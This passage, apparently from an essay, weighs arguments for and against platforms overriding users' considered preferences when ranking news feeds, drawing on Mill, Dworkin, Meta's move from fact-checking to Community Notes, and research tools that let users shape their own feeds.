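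Publicity is also harder to achieve. Facebook announced Click-Gap, so anyone could learn its purpose, but a user could not tell which posts in her feed it had moved. Dworkin suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if learning about it would lead her to reject its influence, so that it stopped working. A platform could check this by labeling some articles "moved up because it challenges your views" and seeing whether people still read them.

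The requirement that a nudge lead toward the good also limits what Campbell's argument can support. Defenders of nudging generally mean the good as the person herself sees it. That would justify putting the school budget report above the outrage story, which Ruth regrets reading, but not overriding her considered judgment. The platform has to put stories in some order, but it can avoid an order she would reject. Campbell also doubts that false beliefs about politicians are obviously harmful to the people who hold them. If they aren't, a platform needs a reason other than the reader's own good to correct them.

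Users' general opinion of nudging would not settle much. Both Campbell and Dworkin describe experiments in which people on the left and right approved of nudges when the example served their own side's cause and disapproved when it served the other side's. Ruth might likewise welcome a feed that nudged everyone toward challenging articles, then object when she saw the ones it chose for her.

### One ranking and three reasons for it

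Suppose Ruth's considered scores are 0.8 for an article that confirms her view of the tax and 0.6 for one that challenges it. If the feed adds a bonus of 0.3 to challenging articles, the challenging one scores 0.9 and moves above the confirming one. Any bonus of more than 0.2 would reverse the order.

How much Ruth loses by her own standards depends on how far down she reads. If she reads only the top article, she gets an article worth 0.6 to her instead of one worth 0.8. If she has a 90% chance of reading the top article and a 50% chance of reading the second, the expected value of the pair falls only from 1.02 to 0.94.

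Whether the bonus is paternalistic depends on who set it and why, even though the user would see the same two articles in the same order regardless.

| Who set the bonus, and why | Dworkin's definition | Looser definition | Definition that counts interference with decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, for her own reasons | No | No | No |
| The platform, for Ruth's good | Only if reordering limits her liberty or autonomy | Yes | Yes |
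| The platform, to protect other people | No | No | No |

If Ruth set the bonus herself, the platform is doing what she asked. Her setting need not conflict with her scores, since what she wants from a whole feed can differ from what she thinks of each article. But if the platform switched the bonus on by default and she never noticed, she hasn't consented to it. If she asks to turn it off and the platform refuses for her own good, the refusal is paternalistic, unless she had asked the platform in advance to refuse.

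Meta used to make posts that came close to breaking its rules, such as sexually suggestive photos, less visible to everyone. It dropped that guideline in 2023 in favor of personalized ranking. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) explains that the company now makes such posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. A user who dislikes suggestive photos may see as few of them as before, but now because Meta is following her preference.

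If the platform set the bonus for Ruth's good, it acted paternalistically, because it reordered the articles in the belief that she had judged them badly. This is hard paternalism, since it overrides her considered judgment.

Adding 0.3 would be different if the scores came from a quick survey. Suppose the platform had found that readers like Ruth underrate challenging articles in surveys, and raise their scores by an average of 0.3 once they have the relevant facts and time to think. If the platform added 0.3 to Ruth's survey scores, it would be estimating her considered judgment, not overriding it. The same adjustment could be an override or an attempt to avoid one, depending on where the original scores came from.

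Now suppose the platform wants to protect other people. The confirming article accuses a local tax official by name, and readers of similar articles have been sending officials threats. The platform isn't acting for Ruth's good, so the bonus isn't paternalistic on any of these definitions, although it changes her feed just as much. To justify the change, the platform would still have to show that the threats are real, that the article's prominence contributes to them, and that moving it down one place would help. Donohue also wonders whether elected officials or regulators, rather than a company, should decide which benefits to society are worth changing a feed for.

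Companies do give such reasons. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* (2025) says that the company makes some content harder to encounter because others may find it problematic, even though individuals may want to see it. That is a weaker reason than preventing threats, since people can find an article problematic without being harmed by it. The stated reasons can also change. In 2019 Facebook listed its work against misinformation under protecting the community, but by 2025 Meta listed misinformation under giving publishers an incentive to produce better content.

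A platform may also want to protect both Ruth and the official. Dworkin's condition is that a paternalistic platform acts "only" for Ruth's good. Taken literally, this means the platform would not be paternalistic if it had even slight concern for someone else. Dworkin asks whether the condition is too strong.

We learn more by asking how large a bonus each reason would support. Suppose protecting the official justifies a bonus of only 0.1. The challenging article would then score 0.7 and stay in second place. It moves into first place only because the platform adds another 0.2 for Ruth's own good, so the reversal is paternalistic. If protecting the official justifies 0.25, the challenging article scores 0.85 and comes first without any bonus for Ruth's sake. The platform's concern for Ruth adds the last 0.05, which doesn't change the order.

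## The case against overriding users, and the replies

A paternalistic correction may still be right, since most people accept some paternalism. Critics of overriding users have five main arguments. In four of them, they predict that the correction will go badly because the corrector will be mistaken, biased, self-interested or distrusted. The fifth, the argument from domination, would hold even if the correction went well.

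### The corrector may be wrong

The best-known argument comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that an authority wants to silence may be true. If the authority silences it because it feels sure the opinion is false, it treats its own certainty as absolute and decides the question for everyone else. Nobody is entitled to do that, because anyone can be wrong.

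Mill wrote that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only better by comparison. He would have accepted that users judge truth poorly, but he still opposed silencing opinions.

Mill also considered the objection that governments should act on their best judgment about dangerous opinions, just as they levy taxes and fight wars even though they sometimes make mistakes about both. He answered that we can rely on a belief only because other people have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it, so a government that silences its critics destroys its own grounds for confidence. Even Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered the most enlightened man of his time, persecuted the Christians.

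The best reply is that demotion isn't silencing. If a platform moves an article from first place to second, the article stays on the newspaper's website, its author can keep defending it, and Ruth can still find it. A corrector who publishes reasons may even add to the discussion. Mill thought that facts have to be "brought before" the mind to have any effect, and that people become wise only by hearing every variety of opinion. Ruth's feed does little to bring her those facts or that variety, though Mill was describing a habit that people keep up for themselves.

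Defenders of correction can add that an expert, though fallible, can judge headlines much better than Ruth does. But suppose the feed again contains 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, and a corrector judges 90% of each kind correctly, compared with Ruth's 70%. The corrector makes 10 mistakes and Ruth makes 30. Yet the corrector demotes nine false headlines and nine true ones, so half of the demoted headlines are true.

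The corrector's mistakes are also harder to discover. If Ruth wrongly rejects a true story, her neighbors may read it and tell her about it. But a single corrector for everybody's feed ranks the same nine true stories low for all of them, so fewer people see the stories and can notice the mistake. Mill's argument therefore still has some force against demotion, especially while a story is new.

Facebook ran into this problem during the 2020 election campaign, when it limited the spread of a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter before fact-checkers had evaluated it. The limit lasted a few hours and became a prominent Republican grievance, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said the company would stop reducing the reach of posts that fact-checkers had not yet evaluated.

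A fact-checker can tell which stories are true, but anyone who corrects Ruth's feed for her own good also has to know what a challenging article is worth to someone with her job, her vote and twenty minutes before bed. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), compare paternalists to central planners, who lack the detailed local knowledge that their plans require.

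### Correctors share the bias

Rizzo and Whitman also argue that paternalists tend to forget their own biases. The economist Bryan Caplan summarizes this part of their work in Bet On It's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*. Paternalists justify correcting people by citing evidence that people are biased. But officials and experts are people too, so the same biases will probably distort their corrections. Paternalists could answer that the biases are mild, but then there would be less to correct.

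For a news feed, the bias is a liking for being told one is right. A corrector who has it will be most convinced that Ruth needs correcting when she disagrees with him, and her feed will look well informed to him if she shares his politics. Mill similarly wrote that people who distrust their own judgment rely on their party, sect, church or class, and it never troubles them that the causes that made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists in Beijing.

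Correctors may even be more biased than the people they correct, because their mistakes don't harm them. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, expect people to indulge their biases more in politics than in private life. If Ruth believes a misleading article about mortgages, she may lose money, but a corrector who demotes an accurate one loses nothing. The argument is less persuasive for political news, where Ruth's mistakes do her little harm either, because her single vote hardly ever decides an election.

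Rizzo and Whitman also worry that one correction will lead to another. No sharp line separates a reasonable bonus for challenging articles from an excessive one, so someone who starts with a bonus of 0.3 has no obvious reason to refuse 0.4. When a correction fails, that can add to the pressure for a stronger one. Rizzo and Whitman describe two scientists who observed that calorie counts on menus had barely changed what people ate, and concluded that governments should make unhealthy food relatively more expensive. Someone might likewise read the Facebook experiments of 2020, in which showing people fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect, and conclude that the platform should have cut more.

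The usual reply is that institutions can check biases that individuals can't. In Mill's example, the Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint. Cass Sunstein accepts much of the criticism. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics* quotes him conceding that planners might be biased, have bad incentives, or find a bias where there is none, but he still thinks correction is "on the table".

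Whether it should stay there depends on how well a real institution does. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, examined the evidence on Community Notes in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Volunteers on X show the bias that Rizzo and Whitman describe. They tend to write notes on their opponents' posts and to rate their own side's notes as helpful. Some studies find that requiring agreement between people who usually disagree keeps many slanted or badly sourced notes from appearing. But the requirement also blocks good notes. One study that the Board cites looked at misleading posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes, and found that X never showed those notes on 74% of the posts. A corrector designed to be fair to both sides would therefore leave most of Ruth's feed unchanged.

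### Permission to help users can serve the platform

A platform or government allowed to override users for their own good also has its own interests, and users can't easily tell whose interests an override serves. So it will probably sometimes use that permission to benefit itself.

Rizzo and Whitman give an example from public health. The World Health Organization and the US National Institutes of Health lowered the weight at which they classify people as overweight, which added more than 35 million Americans to the category. A task force funded mainly by two makers of weight-loss drugs had drafted the report behind the change. Rizzo and Whitman admit that they can't be sure of the motive, and the people who were reclassified can't be sure of it either.

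Facebook's campaign against clickbait raises the same doubt. Stein, in *No, Facebook does not just “show people what they want”*, recalls working at Upworthy, a website famous for its teasing headlines. Its readers spent a long time on the stories, shared them and came back. Facebook was telling the public that its feed let users decide, but Zuckerberg and Chris Cox concluded that users needed higher-quality news. On December 19, 2013, a change to the ranking cut Upworthy's traffic in half.

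Stein admits to a slanted view of the episode, and high engagement doesn't prove that readers were glad they had clicked. Facebook also surveyed users about such posts, so the executives may have been following people's stated preferences. But a user who saw Upworthy disappear from her feed couldn't have known whether the change reflected her own wishes or Cox's taste.

Facebook later learned from surveys which posts users thought were "bad for the world", and tried demoting them. According to Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, the company gave up because people used Facebook less.

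Defenders of correction reply that ranking by engagement already serves the platform's interests. Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, compares it to making Doritos harder to stop eating. He points out that when researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a few weeks, they reported being happier, and many stayed away afterward. So barring platforms from correcting the feed wouldn't protect Ruth from those interests.

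That is a good answer to someone who defends ranking by clicks, but Christiano proposes ranking by considered judgment. If a platform promises Ruth the feed she would want on reflection, she can find out whether it keeps that promise. Researchers could give a sample of users the relevant facts, ask what they wanted, and compare their answers with what they got. But if the platform promises what is good for her whatever she thinks, her complaints aren't evidence that it broke its promise, because a correction she needed would annoy her too. Allowing platforms to override users therefore removes the evidence that would reveal abuse, which may be the best reason not to allow it.

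### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Suppose a slave has a kind master who never gives an order. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition hold that the slave is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. They call this condition domination. On their view, Ruth is unfree in one respect if someone can rearrange what she reads whenever he likes without having to answer to her, even if every change so far has done her good.

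The comparison with a master is strained, since Ruth can close the app, though she may lose some friends by leaving. The better reply is that the platform has the same power whether or not it corrects anything, because a company that ranks by clicks today can rank by something else tomorrow. The argument therefore supports letting someone outside the company make it explain a change and, if necessary, reverse it, but gives no reason to prefer ranking by clicks.

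### Losing the people the correction is for

People discount corrections from people they see as opponents. If the users who believe the most falsehoods also trust fact-checkers the least, a correction will fail to persuade the users it is meant for.

Users' distrust of fact-checkers is not necessarily foolish. A fact-checker who rates many stories from Ruth's party false will look to her much like a biased one, even if he is right every time.

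A platform can try to win trust by giving both sides a say, as Community Notes does. It can also demote stories. Ruth has to believe a label for it to change her mind, but she won't see a demoted story even if she distrusts the people who demoted it. But demotion works best when users don't notice it, and people who worry about domination object most to secret rearrangement.

### Meta's decision of January 2025

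Meta's fact-checking program in the United States is a test of the argument about trust. Outside organizations chose claims to check and published their findings. When they found a post misleading or false, Meta reduced its distribution, according to PolitiFact, one of the partners.

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and build its own version of Community Notes. Zuckerberg said in a video that the system had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). He also accused the fact-checkers of political bias and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created. His public case combined the arguments from fallibility and trust.

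Critics suspected that Meta ended its fact-checking program out of self-interest. Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, reported that Meta's executives had moved quickly after the election to repair relations with conservatives, and that Donald Trump and his allies were pleased. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* was harsher, describing a fresh start that Meta could have if it did whatever Trump wanted. The timing fits this account, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg's stated reasons were insincere.

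The new system no longer overrides users. Meta's current policy, *Community Notes*, states that a note doesn't limit how widely people can share a post. Users see the same posts as before, with extra information on some of them. Notes can also cover opinions and politicians' posts, which the fact-checking program had exempted.

Meta's Community Notes program started slowly. By September 2025, more than 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*, and Meta had published around 900 of them. A year later the program had 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026 alone. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) finds these figures unimpressive because users who see a note have also seen the misleading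 post, and many more saw the post before the note appeared.

Notes and fact-checks also tend to cover different posts. For *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Mantzarlis looked up the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts the bureau had checked on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checking program did.

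Mündges offers a comparison that points the other way. In 2025, Meta put fact-checking labels on about 49 million pieces of content in the European Union, or roughly 135,000 a day, while it publishes about 240 notes a day in the United States. But the European figure includes duplicate posts, to which software copied each fact-checker's verdict, whereas the American figure counts only the notes themselves. Mündges thinks every copy of a post needs its own note, but Meta now lets contributors extend a note to identical posts in the same app. Neither comparison fairly measures how much correction users lost.

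The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since Meta adopted Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote for *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*. About a quarter were about American politics. Some of those notes debunked politicians' claims, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

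None of these figures shows whether people who distrusted the fact-checkers trust the notes. The Oversight Board cites studies in which notes written by users seemed more legitimate than generic warning labels. But the Board's evidence comes mainly from X, and it did not evaluate how well Meta's notes work in the United States. Meta told the Board that it would publish detailed data, but by November 2026 it was publishing only a page of about 40 recent notes.

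So the case only partly supports the argument about trust. A correction program that looked partisan lost political support and didn't survive a change of government. But Meta ended the program, and there is no sign that users had stopped heeding it. Angie Holan, who directs an international network of fact-checkers, told Mantzarlis she fears that the most important claims, especially the polarizing ones, "go unnoted" under the new system.

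The argument from domination fits the case better. Meta didn't ask its users before it started demoting false stories or before it stopped. It didn't consult its Oversight Board about stopping either, as Engadget reports in *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

Meta asked the Oversight Board which other countries should get Community Notes. In March 2026, the Board advised it to leave out repressive countries until it could show that it could protect contributors' privacy. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta committed to implementing the recommendation "in part". In September, it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, though it is not yet publishing notes there and fact-checking continues for now. The Board then urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to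 an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). AFP is one of Meta's fact-checking partners.

A contributor to Just Security argues that the Board can be a meaningful check on the platform's power. It has made Meta explain itself in public. But its policy advice doesn't bind the company, so users still depend on Meta's willingness to follow it.

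### No ranking is neutral

Defenders of correction answer all five arguments by saying that somebody always chooses what a feed shows first. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) says, "There is no 'neutral' here". Bernstein and colleagues argue that today's feeds already promote particular values, mainly the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Even chronological order favors whoever posts most often. Giving users more controls wouldn't avoid the choice, because few people change the defaults, which somebody has to pick.

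This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a platform can avoid responsibility by leaving the feed alone. The engineer who decided that a comment counts five times as much as a click might be wrong about what Ruth should read, just as a corrector might. But anyone who replies that every ranking is an exercise of power must accept that the worries about self-interest and domination apply to the corrected ranking too.

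It also doesn't follow that all rankings are equally acceptable. A waiter has to bring the dishes in some order, but that doesn't entitle him to bring fish to someone who ordered soup. Ranking by considered judgment isn't neutral either, since it puts the reader's wishes ahead of, say, the health of democracy, but Ruth can hold the platform to that standard. Because no ranking is neutral, the platform must choose a standard, but this doesn't settle whether it may choose one that Ruth would reject.

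### Harm to other people

The other general reply is that false and hostile posts harm people besides the reader. Mill himself thought that society may coerce someone to prevent harm to others. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but let the authorities punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Meta still acts on reasons of this kind. After it ended fact-checking in the United States, it continued to remove misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections. If Ruth complains that she wanted to read a false story about where to vote, the company can answer that other people would lose their votes.

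Someone who relies on this reply abandons the paternalistic case for correction altogether, because he no longer claims to know better than Ruth what is good for her. Most of the other arguments against correction still apply, since a corrector can be wrong, biased or self-interested about harm just as he can about truth. Mill argued that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and just as open to dispute. Caplan argues that critics of paternalism who insist too strongly that nobody can know enough to correct people will also have to doubt that anyone can detect harm to others.

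How much this reply justifies depends on what counts as harm. If Ruth reads only her own side on the tax, she may vote badly, and everyone in town will live with the result. But if that were enough to justify overriding her preferences, a platform could make every correction a paternalist wanted and cite harm to others as the reason. The evidence for this kind of harm is also thin, since rearranging feeds has had little measurable effect on what people know about politics. The case is stronger for demoting posts that express contempt or threaten someone. They have identifiable targets, and in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments they made readers colder toward the other party. So harm to others can justify demoting some of the outrage in Ruth's feed, but it hardly justifies demoting accurate articles that agree with her.

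### Who chooses the corrector?

Users who can't judge what is true may also be unable to judge who should correct them. Someone else would then have to choose the corrector, and the same question would arise about that person's judgment.

Judging a fact-checker can be easier than judging a story, because a fact-checker has a track record. Suppose one fact-checker is right about 90% of stories and another about 60%. Ruth waits until the facts behind 20 stories are beyond dispute, then counts how many each fact-checker got right. The better one will have the higher count about 98% of the time, even if Ruth couldn't have judged any of the stories herself when they were new.

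She is more likely to score the fact-checkers by how often they agree with her. If she is right about 70% of stories, and her mistakes are independent of theirs, she will agree with the better fact-checker 66% of the time and with the worse one 54% of the time. Given enough stories, she will still choose the better one. But if the worse one belongs to her party and makes every mistake she makes, plus some of his own, she will agree with him 90% of the time, and she will grow more confident that he is the better one the longer she watches.

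So Ruth can choose a corrector well if she goes by how stories turned out rather than by her own opinion of them. She can't do this for every story. Everyone will know by September whether the school closed, but the two parties may never agree on whether the cuts were fair.

This is a problem for the objector. If Ruth can pick a competent corrector, the platform can let her do so instead of overriding her. If she can't, because she would pick one who shares her mistakes, then executives choosing for her may well pick one who shares theirs. They might do better by using records of how stories turned out, but the platform could show Ruth those records too. A government could choose instead, but voters elect the government, and the objection began with the claim that voters can't be trusted to judge political news.

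## Improving users' judgment without overriding it

Ruth may not need anyone to correct her feed if she can get a clearer idea of what she wants from it. Researchers have built several tools that help users work this out and then rank posts accordingly. Users still make the final decision, so most of the arguments against overriding people don't apply to these tools. But most of the tools don't address the objection that people like to be told they are right, because they don't get users to consider how much agreement they want.

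### Helping users say what they want

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people for their preferences while they scroll through YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Suppose Ruth watches several clips of politicians shouting at each other and then clicks "dislike" on one. The extension offers to help her avoid such clips. If she has asked to see more local history, and the software can't tell whether a video about an old railway counts, it asks her. It also occasionally summarizes what she has been watching.

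Compass removes the videos a user wants to avoid before she reaches them. If fewer than 6% of her videos over two days match something she asked to see more of, it plays and likes matching videos in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend others like them. When that works too slowly, it inserts matching videos itself.

Barua and colleagues tried this with 15 people, who watched YouTube Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had Compass. The other seven could enter the same kinds of preference on a separate page, but they got no prompts and had to remember to update their feeds. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other seven made one refinement in total. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without it, though this partly reflects videos Compass inserted.

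People mostly expressed preferences about topics, such as the Champions League or the history of the Beatles, and seldom mentioned diversity or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues think that prompts inside a feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. Ruth could notice that she is tired of shouting politicians, but she could hardly notice an argument her feed never shows her. Compass would therefore help with the outrage stories she regrets but do little about her preference for agreement.

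A conversation can bring up things that aren't on the screen. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model interview people about a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. The interview covered the feed's purpose, then which topics belonged in it, and finally what made a post good or bad. The model turned the answers into written instructions, which the system used to filter and rate posts from a pool of up to 20,000.

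All 400 participants began by describing a feed in their own words. Half then did the interview, while the other half read a list of the things the interviewer would have asked about and wrote a second description. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Writing a second description brought no clear improvement, so people seem to need questions, not just advice, to work out what they want.

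The interview also made people harder to please. They rated even the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. They may have become clearer about what they wanted, which considered judgment requires. But some complained that the new feed was repetitive. The system rated each post separately, so it could not balance different kinds of posts.

One participant asked for unbiased news from reliable sources. The interview expanded this into a page of instructions to favor short factual updates with source links and penalize partisan commentary. Nobody who wanted vindication would ask for that feed. But another user could use the same interview to shut out every opponent, and Popowski and colleagues worry that people with complete control will choose "candy" over "vegetables". They suggest that the interviewer could recommend more nutritious options.

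Such recommendations would probably have an effect, since participants often repeated the interviewer's examples in their answers, and some copied and pasted them. Ruth might say yes if the interviewer asked whether she would like to see the best arguments against the tax, and also if it asked whether she would like sharp replies to the tax's opponents. Whoever writes the examples therefore has some of the power that a corrector would have, and Ruth would find this influence harder to notice because the resulting instructions would be in her own words. A platform could measure the influence by interviewing similar people with different examples and comparing the resulting feeds.

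### Reasons that a button can't record

A click on "show less" shows that a user disliked a post but not why. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) compared three sets of controls on Bluesky to see what people could express with each. The simplest had only buttons on each post for requesting more or fewer posts like it. The second added filters, requests in ordinary language and a list of users' stored preferences. The third also let users click on a topic within a post, give it a numerical weight, see why a post had appeared, and undo earlier changes.

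Ten people tried all three. With the buttons alone, one person marked a post down because the source didn't seem credible, but the buttons gave them no way to explain that. Another rejected posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system treated this as a dislike of art and design.

The same thing could happen with politics. If Ruth rejects a sneering article by an opponent of the tax, the software may treat this as a rejection of all opponents. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, which removed many tweets from the other political side, relied on answers with just as little detail. Goyal and colleagues' participants could be more precise by clicking on a topic, but they still wanted to choose articles by whether they trusted the source or by the kind of writing. One participant couldn't find a way to ask for opinion pieces, since these rarely contain the word "opinion".

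Another approach lets users choose the values that posts should express. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tolerance, achievement, tradition and power. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's place in the feed depends on

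score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the post's score on a value and each w is the user's weight for it.

Suppose Ruth gives tolerance a weight of 1, power a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A civil article by an opponent of the tax scores 4 on tolerance and 0 on power, so its total is 4. A story written to gloat over an opponent's defeat scores 0 on tolerance and 4 on power, so its total is −2. These weights would remove much of the contempt from her feed without removing articles by the other side. But a civil article by someone who agrees with her would also get 4, so if there were enough of these, she could still read nothing else.

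Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a feed re-ranked by their values. They re-ranked each user's Twitter feed by one value the user considered important, then showed it beside the original without labels. The 141 participants identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set their own weights for the values. They were right 73% of the time if they had changed one weight and about 62% if they had changed more. So the controls change the feed in ways people can notice, though neither experiment tested whether people preferred the new feed or benefited from it.

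When people could adjust all 19 weights, their feeds gained more posts about caring for others than posts about personal success. People also tended to choose weights that matched the values they already held, so a feed like this may confirm a user's values even if it challenges some of her beliefs. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much users can raise or lower a value's weight, based on how common that value is in other people's feeds. That limit might prevent filter bubbles, but it would override any user who wanted to go past it.

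### Giving readers a political slider

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the objection by letting people choose the politics of their news directly. In late 2021, they asked 102 Americans for their opinions on eleven topics, such as abortion and taxes. The software used the answers to guess which articles each person would like. Each person then spent about an hour voting 30 articles up or down, and the software adjusted its recommendations after each vote.

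Half the participants could also see the average political stance of the articles the software recommended on each topic, and could change it with a slider. The software sent them to the sliders after every five articles, so the experiment measured how people use such a control but not whether they would seek it out.

Each article had a political rating from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). Liu and colleagues measured how extreme a feed was by averaging its articles' ratings, ignoring minus signs. They measured its diversity by how evenly the articles were spread across the five ratings, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (equal shares). The table applies both measures to four imaginary feeds.

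| Articles in the feed | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all five ratings | 1.2 | 1 |
| Equal shares of −1, 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Equal shares of −2, −1 and 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Only −1 | 1 | 0 |

Participants whose feeds began at a medium or high level of extremeness used the sliders to reduce it by about 0.4, while similar participants without sliders saw little change. Among participants who began with the mildest feeds, extremeness rose by 0.15 for those with sliders and fell slightly for those without. That rise could be chance on its own, but the difference between the two groups was significant. These groups are small, and of the changes in extremeness, only the fall in the medium group remains significant after the researchers' correction for testing four hypotheses on each measure.

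Diversity fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. So the sliders didn't cause the narrowing, since voting on articles was enough to produce it.

Whether this supports the objection depends on which articles people gave up, and the diversity score doesn't show that. A reader who drops only the far left and the far right goes from the first row of the table to the second. Her score falls by 0.32, nearly twice the average fall in the experiment, though she may have lost no argument worth hearing. A reader who drops everything to the right of center goes from the first row to the third, and her score falls by the same amount.

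The most left-leaning group began at an average stance of about −1.9, and those with sliders moved 0.44 toward the center, to about −1.5. At that average, few of their articles can have come from the right, so they seem to have wanted a milder version of their own side's news.

The starting point may also have been wrong. The software assumed that people with strong opinions wanted strongly partisan articles, but a person can be certain that abortion should be legal without wanting to read the angriest writers who agree. Some of the movement, both toward the center and outward, may simply have corrected bad guesses.

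On balance, the experiment counts against the fear that people with more control over their feeds will move to the extremes. It also fits the objection's first premise, since people did narrow their feeds, and those on the left stayed mostly on their own side. That could be a reasonable preference, because someone who finds her own side's newspapers more reliable and dislikes shouting would choose much the same feed.

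Participants were poor judges of how varied their news had been. Both groups said they had seen diverse political perspectives. Liu and colleagues then showed the people without sliders a chart of the articles they had read, and far fewer of them still thought so. People need this sort of information to make a considered judgment, but they got it at the end, when they could no longer change anything. A better test would show people the chart first and then let them adjust the feed. The sliders don't seem to have made people aware of how varied their news was, perhaps because they showed only an average. A feed split evenly between the far left and the far right has the same average as one with only centrist articles.

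### Asking the feed not to listen

Some people want to limit their own influence over what they see. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me", and another wanted some uncurated posts mixed in to keep finding new things. Six of the ten participants wanted more variety or balance. None of the three sets of controls let them ask for it, because each control acted on only one kind of post, not on the overall mix.

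A platform could easily offer this by reserving every tenth place in the feed for a random post. Like the bonus for challenging articles, this wouldn't override Ruth if she had asked for it. But it might not challenge her, since a random post is more likely to be about cooking than about the tax. To hear from the other side, she would have to ask for that specifically.

Suppose that on a calm Sunday, Ruth asks the platform for three challenging articles a day, from Monday to Saturday. On Monday morning she is late for work, the first headline annoys her, and she tells the platform to stop.

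Ruth consented on Sunday, and the platform can do as she asked without having an opinion about what is good for her, so it is not clearly paternalistic for it to carry on. Similarly, in Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens, and they are following his earlier orders when they ignore his pleas for release and pull the ropes tighter.

But Odysseus knew in advance what would be wrong with his later judgment, whereas Ruth may have learned something by Monday. If the "challenging" articles the platform shows her are just strings of insults, her request to stop is better informed than her request to start, and the platform should follow it. If she is only in a hurry, Sunday's request is more likely to be her considered judgment. The platform usually can't tell which of these is true.

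One solution is for the platform to wait a day before stopping, which is usually long enough for a bad mood to pass. Suppose Ruth would withdraw a hasty cancellation within the day if she could, but would otherwise not reconsider until the next Sunday. If the platform stops at once and the cancellation was hasty, she misses 18 articles that she wanted. If it waits and she meant the cancellation, she has to scroll past three articles that she didn't want. If each article counts equally, waiting is better as long as more than one in seven of her cancellations is hasty. The proportion would have to be higher if the unwanted articles upset her. Ruth could also choose the delay herself on Sunday, since she knows better than the platform how often she changes her mind.

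A commitment is harder to defend the longer it lasts. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill doubted that any agreement should be impossible to back out of, except perhaps one about money. Holding Ruth to a resolution for a year would mean ignoring whatever she had since learned from the articles.

Users may also stop giving feedback if it seems to have no effect. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants asked to see less of something, saw it again, and said they would give up after about two more such posts. A platform might keep more of its users' trust by explaining the delay whenever it applies.

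Self-binding meets the objection for people who want to hear opposing views but lack the patience in the moment, though it does nothing for people who always prefer agreement.

### The right to another feed in the European Union

European Union law already gives users some choice. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors that decide what they recommend. If a platform offers more than one ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, in the part of the service where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behavior.

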